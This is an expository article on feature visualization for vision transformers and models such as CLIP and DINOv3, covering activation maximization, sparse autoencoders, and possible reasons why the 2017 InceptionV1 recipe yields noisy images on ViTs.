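# Feature visualization on vision transformers and large image models

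## Feature visualization, vision transformers and CLIP: the background

Feature visualization is a family of methods for finding out what a part of an image-recognition network responds to. A researcher picks a part, synthesizes an image that activates it strongly, and examines the result. Researchers refined these methods on convolutional networks, the dominant design for image models until around 2020, and especially on InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a Google network from 2014. Most large image models now use another design, the vision transformer (ViT), on which the older methods produce mostly noise or repeated texture. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) lists clinical decision support and autonomous driving among the current uses of such models, so there is some practical interest in knowing what their parts respond to.

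The part under study, called a "unit", can be almost anything in the network that yields a single number, such as one neuron, the summed output of a channel, the score for a class, or a feature that a second model has extracted.

### Activation maximization

The basic idea is an optimization problem. Let *a(x)* be the activation of the chosen unit when the network processes image *x*. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) states the bare version, which is to find the image with the highest *a(x)*. In practice that version gives unreadable images, so most methods subtract a penalty. In the form that Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, use, the target is

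$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

Here *R(x)* is large for images that don't look like photographs, for instance because neighbouring pixels differ wildly, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the activation. Nobody has a formula for how much an image looks like a photograph, so every choice of *R* only approximates this.

The search for *x\** usually starts from random noise and proceeds in small steps. The computer runs the current image through the network to the chosen unit and records its activation. It then works backwards through the same layers to compute how much the activation would change if each colour value in the image (150,528 of them for 224 by 224 pixels) rose slightly. The penalty contributes its own derivative, and the computer shifts each value a little in the direction that raises the total. It then repeats the process with the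 altered image. As *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains, activation maximization uses the same method as training, but changes the image instead of the weights, which stay fixed.

A simpler way to study a unit is to search a dataset for its top-activating images, the photographs on which it is most active. The usual reason for optimizing an image instead, given in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), is that optimization separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. Photographs that activate a dog-fur unit will also contain grass, collars and owners, which an optimized image need not include. However, optimization tends to return one extreme example, which may show only one side of what the unit responds to, whereas a dataset shows a range of weak and strong activations. Most researchers therefore look at both.

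### The 2017 recipe

Maximizing a unit's activation without constraints produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit. Olah and colleagues traced part of the problem to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they admitted that they did not fully understand it. They also noted that these images are related to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that mislead a classifier. Their remedy, which became standard, combines a different parameterization of the image, extra weight on coarse structure, and random perturbations during optimization.

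The Fourier parameterization can represent any image as a sum of waves, from slow ones that make up broad areas of light and dark to fast ones that make up grain and sharp detail. The optimizer adjusts the strengths and positions of the waves, and an inverse Fourier transform turns them into pixels before each pass through the network. In ordinary photographs, red, green and blue rise and fall together, so the recipe also re-expresses the colour channels to remove that correlation.

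Low-frequency waves carry most of the energy in natural images. The recipe reflects this by multiplying each wave by a fixed weight that is larger for low frequencies, so a step of a given size changes broad shapes much more than fine grain. The weighting changes the path of the search and can change which peak of the objective it climbs, but it doesn't move the peaks themselves. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the reweighting only speeds up the search or also constrains the image.

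Finally, the recipe disturbs the image at random before every step. It pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. A noise pattern that works only at one exact alignment with the network's filters loses its effect under such treatment, while an eye or a curve survives it. In the notation of Fel and colleagues, with *z* for the adjustable waves, *w* for the frequency weights, *F*⁻¹ for the inverse Fourier transform and τ for a random transformation, the whole recipe reads

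$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\, a\big(\tau(F^{-1}(z \odot w))\big) \,\big], \qquad x^* = F^{-1}(z^* \odot w)$$

The transformations and the description of the image replace the penalty *R*. Each published picture took 2,560 steps with Adam, a common gradient-based optimizer.

This worked well enough on InceptionV1 for Olah and colleagues to publish a picture for every channel. The network was trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and the pictures showed increasingly complex features in successive layers. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the blog post that announced the article, gives the order as edges, textures, patterns, then parts of objects.

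A single image could still be misleading. One unit in a middle layer produced an image with eyes and downward curves, much like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture. The photographs supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. This combination is harder to attribute to a misleading image, and Olah and colleagues took it as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to visualize.

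### One image through a vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to images with as few changes as they could. ViT-B/16, their "Base" model with 16×16-pixel patches, has 86 million parameters and is a convenient example.

The model cuts a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A linear map turns these into a vector called the patch token, which in this model also has 768 numbers. The model adds a position embedding to each patch token, a learned vector for the patch's place in the image, because the later layers otherwise have no information about its position. It also puts a CLS (for "classification") token at the front of the sequence, which starts out the same for every image. The later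 layers then process 197 tokens of 768 numbers each.

These tokens pass through 12 blocks with the same structure but different learned weights. Every block begins with attention, the only operation that moves information between tokens. The block computes three short vectors from each token, called a query, a key and a value. For each token, it scores the query against the keys of all 197 tokens, converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. ViT-B/16 does this in 12 parallel "heads", each using vectors of 64 numbers, and merges the results.

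The feed-forward layer comes next and processes each token separately, using the same weights for all of them. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each through a non-linearity called GELU, and projects the result back down to 768. GELU pushes strongly negative values to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The 3,072 intermediate numbers are the closest thing a ViT has to the neurons of older networks, and the 12 blocks have 36,864 of them in total. Both attention and the feed-forward layer add their output to the token instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

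After the last block, a linear layer computes one score per class, the logit, from the CLS token. The CLS token seems to gather its summary of the image late rather than gradually. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) kept it apart from the patch tokens until the twelfth block, and the model still classified 78.61 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, against 84.20 per cent normally.

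A convolutional channel, by contrast, comes from one small filter that the network slides over the image. Its output is a map with one number for each position. Each number depends only on a window of pixels around its position, called the receptive field, which is small in early layers and widens with depth. By construction, location in the map corresponds to location in the image.

A ViT has no such window, because attention lets any token draw on any other from the first block onwards. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers of trained ViTs attended to most of the image, while others stayed local. One can still read a single feed-forward neuron at all 196 patch tokens and lay the values out as a 14 by 14 map. In most layers, this map lines up with the picture. For example, Ghiasi and colleagues show a neuron in the fifth block that is active on the gravel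 in a photograph and inactive on the lizard sitting on it. The model learns this alignment in training, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it, and it largely disappears in the last block. Because attention connects all the patches, the gradient used in activation maximization can reach every pixel of the image, even from one patch of an early neuron.

### CLIP and DINOv3

InceptionV1 and the original ViTs learned from class labels, so each of their output units corresponds to a named class. Many image models in use today learned in other ways.

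CLIP, from OpenAI, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and lowers it for every other image-text combination in the batch. With their batch size of 32,768, each image has one correct text and 32,767 wrong ones. The trained model can classify images without further training by encoding the class names as text and picking the name whose vector is closest to the image's. In this way CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples. Some CLIP image encoders are convolutional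 and others are ViTs. SigLIP and its successor SigLIP 2 are later, similar models that use a different loss function.

Meta trained DINOv3 by self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from images alone, without text or labels (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025, *DINOv3*). The main training set holds 1.689 billion images selected from about 17 billion public Instagram images. An image-level objective trains the model to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image, and a patch-level objective trains it to reconstruct the representations of hidden patches. The largest model is a ViT with 6.7 billion parameters, 40 blocks and tokens of 4,096 numbers each. Meta also released smaller ViTs trained to imitate the largest one.

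During long training runs, the patch tokens grew more similar to the CLS token and stopped representing specific locations in the image. Siméoni and colleagues countered this with an extra loss that keeps the pattern of similarities between patches close to that of an earlier version of the model. The main difficulty in visualizing DINOv3 is that its units have no labels, so there is no "shark" logit to maximize and no caption to check a picture against.

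### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars is a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it at the AI company Anthropic, using networks small enough to understand completely. In one experiment a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as the points of a pentagon. The directions then overlap, so an active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together, so this interference does little harm. Large networks have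 room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

How likely features are to line up with single neurons depends on the part of the network. In the middle of a feed-forward layer, the non-linearity acts on each number separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, so any one of its 768 numbers is as arbitrary a direction as any other. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was unclear how far their results from toy models carry over to real networks. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition a hypothesis, though it reports that many of the directions researchers have since extracted come much closer to having a single meaning than individual neurons do.

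The usual tool for extracting them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second model that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Given an activation vector *v*, it computes a much longer vector φ(*v*) and rebuilds *v* from it:

$$\phi(v) = \sigma\big(W_{enc}^{\top}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{dec}^{\top}\,\phi(v) + b$$

The function σ sets negative values to zero, or keeps only the *K* largest values. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖*v* − *v̂*‖². In the simplest version, it also minimizes the sum of the entries of φ(*v*), so that only a few are active for any one input. Each entry of φ(*v*) is a feature, and the matching row of *W_dec* is its direction in the original space. Colin and colleagues trained SAEs with ten times as many features as the layer has dimensions (7,680 for a ViT of width 768) and allowed 38 to be active at each patch.

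*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested SAEs on CLIP by scoring how similar the images that activate a unit are. In the five layers examined, the best raw neuron scored 0.01, while the best feature of a standard SAE as wide as the layer scored between 0.57 and 0.73. Wider SAEs scored higher, but they also have more features to pick the best from, so the equal-width comparison is more informative. When people chose which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, they agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. An SAE feature is a differentiable function of the image, like any neuron, so activation maximization applies to it without modification.

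### Readable and faithful

People want visualizations that they can interpret and that lead them to correct conclusions about the network.

Whether people can understand a visualization has to be tested with people. *VITAL* (2025), which introduces a newer visualization method, had 58 participants rate how well an image fitted a given word, compare images with photographs that strongly activate the same neuron, and describe images in their own words. Free description is the most demanding of these tasks, since a class name tells participants what the image should show. Participants' confidence is a poor guide to how well they have understood. Colin and colleagues showed people a synthesized image of an SAE feature together with nine top-activating photographs and heatmaps, then asked them either to click where the feature would be active in a new photograph or to describe the feature. Of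 the six models tested, DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, had the highest confidence among participants who wrote descriptions but the lowest score in the clicking task, 71 compared with 86 for a ViT of the same size trained on labels. Because participants also saw photographs and heatmaps, these scores do not isolate the contribution of the synthesized image.

Faithfulness is harder to check by eye. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. To show that this is possible, they added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a natural image or a visualization in progress, and sends the two along different paths. They could then make the network's visualizations show anything, including the Mona Lisa,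 while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. The experiment shows that a clear picture can entirely misrepresent how a unit responds to photographs, although few people will meet a network rigged in this way. Geirhos and colleagues also found that the ordinary InceptionV1 processes visualizations and photographs differently, though to a lesser degree.

Making feature visualizations more readable can make them less faithful to the network. The most reliable way to get a realistic picture is to have an image generator produce it and optimize only the generator's input. Fel and colleagues object that it is then no longer possible to separate the contribution of the network under study from that of the generator.

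## Why the InceptionV1 method fails on a vision transformer

Fel and colleagues used the 2017 method to maximize the "white shark" logit of a ViT trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and got an unreadable image. Adding more random transformations did not help. They had the same trouble with ResNet50V2, a 50-layer convolutional network from 2016, so the problem is not specific to transformers.

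### The excess of high frequencies

To see what was wrong with these images, Fel and colleagues compared their frequency spectrum with that of photographs. A frequency spectrum gives the magnitude, or strength, of each wave in an image. In photographs, magnitude is roughly inversely proportional to frequency, so a wave that repeats 50 times across the picture is typically about a fiftieth as strong as one that repeats once. The researchers optimized ten images for each of the ViT's 1,000 class logits, averaged the magnitudes |*F*(*x*)| over all of them, and did the same for the ImageNet training set. The optimized images had far more energy at high frequencies than the photographs.

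They add that they did not observe this in older models such as LeNet, a small network from the 1990s for reading digits, or VGG, a convolutional network from 2014. Much of the argument about causes depends on this one-sentence remark, which they present without spectra.

The measurement doesn't show whether the excess fine grain makes the images unreadable or is a by-product of something else. The grain is probably not the whole problem, because MACO, a later method that forces the magnitudes to match those of photographs, still produces highly repetitive patterns, according to *VITAL*.

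Fel and colleagues also tested whether the recipe's images help people predict what activates a network. Participants saw images made for a class logit, then had to say which of two copies of a photograph, each with different parts covered, would activate the logit more. Those who saw images from the 2017 recipe did not do significantly better than a control group who saw none. The ViT was harder to predict than VGG16 or ResNet50, but the comparison with the control group pools all three networks, so it doesn't show that the recipe is useless on the ViT.

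Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) had more success in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, where they optimized Fourier coefficients for the class logits of three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. Their ViT images show red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly", but are more diffuse than the convolutional networks' images and lack clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention connecting the whole image, but did not test that explanation. They also got recognizable images from ResNet50V2. Both teams judged readability largely by eye and their settings differed, so "failure" here can mean anything from noise to a blurry but recognizable butterfly.

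### The low-frequency boost

Fel and colleagues suggest that the recipe's extra weight on low frequencies may stop working when a model is too deep, and that high frequencies may eventually come through. They don't say how depth would cause this.

An idealized calculation shows how boosting low frequencies can fail. Suppose the weights are proportional to 1/*f*, as magnitudes in photographs roughly are. Adam moves each adjustable number by about the same amount per step, whatever the size of its gradient. In a 224-pixel image, the finest wave along one axis repeats 112 times, so it changes 112 times more slowly than a wave that repeats once. But the total change also depends on whether the steps go in the same direction. If the gradient pushes the fine wave the same way at all 2,560 steps, the changes add up to 2,560 step lengths. If it pushes the broad wave back and forth at random, most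 of the changes cancel and leave about √2,560 ≈ 51. The fine wave then ends up a little under half as strong as the broad one, instead of about a hundredth as strong. *Feature Visualization* also warns that the method, though it resists high frequencies, lets them form when the gradient consistently pushes for them.

If the boost fails because of the network's depth, adding blocks to an otherwise identical network should increase the excess, and a stronger boost should help. Fel and colleagues' comparison cannot test the first prediction, because VGG and a ViT differ in much more than depth. There is some evidence on the second prediction.

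Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimized images to match the CLIP vector of a caption. Their main model was ViT-B/32, which has 12 blocks and 32-pixel patches. They built the image from components *P_r* at resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, each enlarged to full size:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Components at nearly every resolution can contribute to a broad shape, but only the highest-resolution ones can hold fine detail, so this in effect strongly boosts low frequencies. Optimizing the pixels directly produced noise. Adding random changes to the image and averaging over several CLIP models produced some structure. Also using components of different resolutions produced recognizable scenes. The power spectrum of the one image analysed fell off as 1/*f*², as in photographs.

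This is good evidence that some of the images a ViT scores highly are readable, and that the parameterization affects whether the search finds them. The work doesn't vary depth, though, and its target is a caption's vector rather than a class logit. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason.

Zhu and Cangelosi's results suggest that losing the low-frequency boost is not enough to make a ViT's images unreadable, since their algorithm as published has no low-frequency weights and its images are still readable.

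### Imperceptible patterns

The usual explanation for why unconstrained optimization produces noise is that ordinary networks are not adversarially robust. Suppose shifting each colour value by an invisible amount raises a logit by 0.0001. Over 150,528 values this adds up to 15, which is a lot for a logit. In a network this sensitive, the optimizer raises the logit more by adding coordinated fine-grained noise than by drawing a shark.

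An experiment by Fel and colleagues fits this account. When they removed the random transformations from the 2017 recipe on FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts several patch sizes, the average logit rose from 3.22 to 12.4. The patterns that the transformations suppress therefore activate the unit strongly. The images also moved further from photographs. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones in a network's feature space, rose from 259 to 312.5.

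If the method fails because the model isn't robust, a robust model of the same design should give cleaner images. Fel and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarially robust models showed high-frequency patterns less often. Robust versions of CLIP's image encoder allow the same comparison for a ViT.

This explains why the recipe needs constraints, but not why they are enough for InceptionV1 and too weak for a ViT, since InceptionV1 and VGG are not robust either. Ghiasi and colleagues cite several studies in which ViTs withstood many kinds of adversarial alteration, which would suggest that ViTs should produce cleaner images.

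### Noise from the architecture

Some of the noise in a gradient is unrelated to what the network has learned. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that attribution maps, which mark the pixels that matter most for an output, inherit high-frequency noise from the gradient. In ResNet50, this noise jumps at each max-pooling layer. Such a layer passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so during backpropagation that value's position receives the whole gradient and the others receive zero. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the high frequencies.

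This causal claim has the best controls of any in this area, but it does little to explain why the method fails on ViTs. VGG16 showed the same noise, yet Fel and colleagues saw no excess in the final images from VGG, so a noisy gradient is evidently not enough to make the method fail. In addition, the standard ViT has no max-pooling. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering high frequencies out of the gradient improved attribution maps less for a ViT than for convolutional networks, and they suspect that something different happens in transformers.

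The patch grid is one candidate. In ViT-B/16, the linear map from a patch's colour values *x_p* to its token *t_p* is a 768 × 768 matrix *E*. Going backwards, the gradient for the pixels of that patch is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_p} = E^{\top}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial t_p}$$

Each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so the gradient over a patch is a mixture of 768 fixed patterns, in proportions that depend only on the gradient at that patch's token. Nothing in the formula makes the gradient continue smoothly into the next patch. The embedding matrix *E* also has as many outputs as inputs, so it need not discard any fine detail.

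Recent work on attribution has found traces of this grid. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 under the same protocol, and only the ViT's heatmaps had a visible patchwise structure. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the grid as a source of aliasing and averages a model's predictions over different grid positions to reduce it. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), judging only by eye, found fine texture aligned with the attention windows in Swin, a ViT that restricts attention to local windows.

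Attention may add noise of its own. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write each layer as *F*(*X*) = *L*(*X*)*X* + *B*, where *L*(*X*) is a linear map that itself depends on the input, as attention weights do. The derivative then has two parts:

$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big)X$$

The term *L*(*X*) is the effect of the input with the attention weights held fixed. The other term is the effect of the input on those weights, and it can amplify fine, unstable components. Wróbel and colleagues leave this other term out of their attribution maps and average *L*(*X*) over small rotations, shifts and added noise, which also suppresses the grid. Activation maximization normally uses the full gradient, which includes both terms.

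The grid probably matters less in feature visualization than in a single attribution map. The 2017 recipe randomly shifts the image by up to a full patch width in ViT-B/16, so the grid falls in a different place each time and its effect should partly average out. These attribution results also concern gradients at ordinary photographs, and it is an open question whether the artefacts build up over thousands of optimization steps.

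### Narrow vectors

Ghiasi and colleagues blame the choice of unit. They got noise from a ViT's key, query and value vectors but readable images from its feed-forward neurons, and they attribute the difference to width. Their explanation amounts to superposition: a vector of only 768 numbers mixes its features, so maximizing one number produces a jumbled image, while the feed-forward layer's 3,072 numbers leave more room to keep features separate. If so, early layers should be easier to visualize because they have fewer features to store. Ghiasi and colleagues do report roughly meaningful images from the inputs to early attention layers and worse ones from deeper layers.

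They present this as a belief, and their comparison changes more than the width. They read the feed-forward neurons just after GELU, and a non-linearity like this also favours features that line up with single neurons, so either the width or the GELU could account for the result.

Mixed features also explain the white shark poorly, because a class logit is meant to represent one thing. Width could still play some part, since 1,000 class directions cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so raising one logit tends to disturb others. But the recipe did no better on ResNet50V2, whose final vector has 2,048 numbers, enough for 1,000 perpendicular directions. Fel and colleagues measured an FID of 318 for ResNet50V2's logit images, against 258 for the ViT's.

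### An untypical optimum

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the trouble lies in maximizing at all. Maximizing the penalized objective *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) is the same as finding the densest point of the probability distribution

$$\pi(x) \propto \exp\big(a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

In high dimensions, the densest point of a distribution can be very unlike the samples that one draws from it.

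The standard example is a Gaussian, such as an image of 150,528 colour values, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, where 0 is mid-grey. The density is highest when every value is 0, which gives a plain grey image. But a sample's squared distance from that image is a sum of 150,528 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is about √150,528 ≈ 388, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. By the bound that Zhou and colleagues prove, the chance that a sample falls within half that distance of the grey image is at most *e*^(−9*d*/64), which for *d* = 150,528 is less than 1 in 10^9,000. Every sample looks like television static instead of plain grey because, although the density is higher near zero, there is vastly more volume further out.

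They also prove that an imprecise optimizer has the same problem. If it nearly always stops within some radius of the peak, and that region contains almost none of the distribution's probability, its outputs still differ almost entirely from typical samples. To reach typical images, its errors would have to be about as large as the distance of 388, which would make it closer to a sampler than an optimizer.

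The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't explain why the method fails on ViTs and works on InceptionV1. It applies equally to InceptionV1, which takes images of the same size and gives readable pictures. It also doesn't predict an excess of high frequencies. In the Gaussian example, the peak is a perfectly smooth image, while typical samples are noisy. Explaining the measured spectrum also requires an account of how the network's activation depends on fine detail in the image.

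The experiments don't settle the question either. Zhou and colleagues compared methods on a mixture of four Gaussians in two dimensions, where the effect of high dimension is absent. They also tested a convolutional version of DINOv3. Images from activation maximization often had high-frequency artefacts, and human raters gave their sampling method 2.92 out of 4 for interpretability and MACO 1.92. But their sampler relies on a trained image generator, so the improvement could come from what the generator learned from photographs and not from replacing maximization with sampling.

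### Why a ViT can ignore fine detail and still produce it

Ghiasi and colleagues found something that seems to contradict all this. When they removed the high frequencies from ImageNet test images, the accuracy of ResNets fell sharply, while ViTs were much less affected. *Beyond Compression* (2026) also summarizes work by researchers who argue that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter, weakening high frequencies more and more with depth. Both results make it odd that images optimized for a ViT fill up with high frequencies.

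The two results are compatible because removing detail from a photograph is different from adding it without limit. A unit might, for example, simply add the strengths of one broad wave and one fine wave. If the broad wave has strength 50 in a photograph and the fine wave has strength 1, deleting the fine wave lowers the activation by only about 2 per cent. But the optimizer can strengthen the fine wave without limit, and each unit of added strength raises the activation as much as it would for the broad wave. There are also many more fine waves than broad ones. In a 224 × 224 image, about 95 per cent of the waves have a frequency above 28 cycles per image, a quarter of the maximum along one axis.

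The low-pass argument about attention also concerns a different kind of frequency. Attention mixes whole tokens, so it smooths out variation from one patch to the next. A 14 × 14 grid of patches can represent at most seven cycles across the image in each direction. Finer detail is inside the patches. The patch embedding turns it into the 768 numbers of a token, and averaging tokens does not necessarily remove it.

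A result from Muzellec and colleagues supports this. They tested how well the gradient predicts the change in a network's output when the image changes slightly, and found that removing the gradient's high frequencies barely worsened the prediction. The results were similar for ResNet50V2, ConvNeXt and a ViT. A gradient can therefore contain a lot of high-frequency detail that matters little for photographs, but an optimizer that follows the gradient will still add that detail to the image.

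This reconciliation is plausible, but a direct test would have to measure a ViT's response to added high-frequency patterns as well as to missing ones.

### Depth, size, data and architecture

Parameter count is the easiest explanation to rule out. VGG16 has about 138 million parameters, ViT-B/16 has 86 million, and ResNet50V2 has about 26 million. If size alone caused the failure, VGG16 should have given the worst results of the three.

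The method can fail without extra training data, since it fails on the usual ResNet50V2, which was trained on the same ImageNet photographs as VGG16. More data could still worsen the failure in models such as CLIP and DINOv3, whose training differs from ImageNet classification in both the amount of data and the objective.

The transformer architecture isn't necessary for the failure either, since ResNet50V2 also causes trouble. *VITAL* reports that most earlier methods also work poorly on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022. ConvNeXt is weaker evidence, because its designers borrowed several features from ViTs, including a first layer that cuts the image into non-overlapping patches. Fort and Whitaker found that their method worked about as well on CLIP models that are not ViTs as on those that are, which suggests that the architecture matters little with a good enough parameterization.

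Depth remains a possible explanation, but the networks differ in other ways too. ResNet50V2, ConvNeXt and ViTs all have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalization layers, which rescale activations. LeNet, VGG16 and the original InceptionV1 have no skip connections and no batch or layer normalization. Any of these differences, or a combination, could explain why the method works on some networks and fails on others. Training one ViT design at several depths on the same photographs, and measuring the spectrum of its logit images at each depth, would isolate the effect of depth.

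## Choosing which part of a vision transformer to visualize

Feature visualization usually targets a channel in a convolutional network, but a ViT has no single equivalent. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty for Grad-CAM, a method that turns a layer's channels and gradients into a heatmap. They list six places in a transformer block that could take the place of the channels, including the attention weights, the output of each head and the output of the feed-forward layer. Most of the 175 papers they examined that use Grad-CAM on ViTs or similar models don't fully explain how they adapted the method.

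Activation maximization can produce a readable picture or noise, depending on which part of the vision transformer (ViT) it targets. Ghiasi and colleagues were the first to show this on a wide range of ViTs.

### The method of Ghiasi and colleagues

Let $A_{l,p,i}(x)$ be entry *i* of the vector for patch *p* in block *l*, when the network processes image *x*. Ghiasi and colleagues maximize the sum of this one entry over all patches:

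$$\mathcal{L}(x,l,i) = \sum_{p} A_{l,p,i}(x)$$

Summing entry *i* over all patches treats it like a convolutional channel. Every patch that contains the right pattern adds to the sum, so optimization favors images that repeat the pattern.

To keep the image smooth they use total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, a method for finding and editing a network's features, defines it as

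$$TV(x) = \sum_{c}\sum_{u}\sqrt{\Delta_{\text{down}}(c,u)^2 + \Delta_{\text{right}}(c,u)^2}$$

Here *u* runs over the pixels and *c* over the three colour channels. The two Δ terms are the differences between a pixel's value and those of the pixels directly below it and to its right. A plain grey image has a total variation of zero, and television static has a very high one.

The formula that Ghiasi and colleagues print has a sign error. It maximizes the activation *plus* λ*TV*, with λ = 0.00005, which would reward the noise that the term is meant to suppress. In a maximization the penalty needs a minus sign:

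$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_{k}\big[\,\mathcal{L}(a_k(x),l,i) - \lambda\,TV(a_k(x))\,\big]$$

Code usually minimizes a loss, so the same objective becomes −𝓛 + λ*TV*, with a plus sign before the penalty. The published pictures are smooth, so the error probably arose in converting between the two conventions.

Each *a_k* is a random alteration of the image, and every step uses eight altered copies. Jitter shifts the image by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, which is two patch widths in ViT-B/16. ColorShift multiplies each colour channel by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.72 and adds a random constant, so a pattern that depends on one exact colour balance loses its advantage. The last alteration adds independent noise to every pixel. Ghiasi and colleagues call it Gaussian smoothing. It smooths the objective without blurring the image, because a pattern has to activate the neuron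 on average over many slightly different images. The noise starts with a standard deviation of 0.5 and shrinks to zero over the 400 steps, which allows finer detail to form towards the end. Generating an image takes at most 90 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

They don't list Fourier parameterization or a low-frequency boost among their techniques. Like Zhu and Cangelosi's results, this suggests that readable images of a ViT don't depend on the 2017 recipe's frequency weights.

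### Feed-forward neurons against keys, queries and values

The method produced adversarial patterns for the keys, queries and values of ViT-B/16, and these looked alike in early and deep blocks. But it produced readable images for the 3,072 feed-forward activations just after the GELU in each of the 12 blocks. These images progressed from edges and textures to parts and then whole objects, much as in convolutional networks. In versions of the model trained with CLIP, some deeper neurons responded to broader concepts such as music.

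Ghiasi and colleagues published galleries of visualizations for 38 models. These include DeiT, a family of ViTs trained on ImageNet, as well as Swin and Twins, which restrict some of their attention to parts of the image. They judged readability by eye and paired each visualization with the photographs that most activate the same neuron. This evidence is impressively broad, but it can't be used to estimate what share of neurons give a useful picture.

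Visualizations of ViTs had better backgrounds than those of convolutional networks, and one neuron in the sixth block responded to grass and snow but not to the wolf in the scene. To test whether ViTs make more use of backgrounds, the researchers blanked out the labelled object in ImageNet photographs and measured how often the correct class was still among the model's top five predictions. ViT-B/16 kept 31.6 per cent of its normal accuracy, compared with 18.7 per cent for ResNet-50.

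One proposed explanation for the difference between components is that a vector of 768 numbers has to mix more features than a wider one of 3,072.

The alternative explanation is that the GELU makes single entries meaningful, whereas nothing does so for keys, queries and values. An attention head uses a query *q* and a key *k* only through their dot product, and for any rotation *R*,

$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk) = q\cdot k$$

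Rotating all the queries and keys of a head in the same way changes what each entry means but not the network's output. The same holds for the values if the matrix that merges the heads reverses the rotation. Training may happen to align some features with single entries, but nothing in the architecture favors this. The same is not true after the GELU, because rotating the GELU's inputs changes the network's output.

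Training the same ViT with feed-forward layers of different widths, such as 768 and 3,072, and comparing the images would test whether width matters. If it does, the narrow layer should give much worse images. It might not, because Ghiasi and colleagues include DeiT-tiny in their galleries of successful visualizations. That model has tokens of 192 numbers and a feed-forward layer of 768, the same width that supposedly makes keys and queries unreadable in ViT-B/16. However, such a small model may also have fewer features to store.

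A second control would maximize random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space instead of single neurons, which would keep the width but remove the alignment. If the random directions gave noise, width alone would not be enough. Maximizing neurons before the GELU would not work as a control, because GELU rises steadily for positive inputs. At any one patch, the image that maximizes a neuron's input therefore also maximizes its output.

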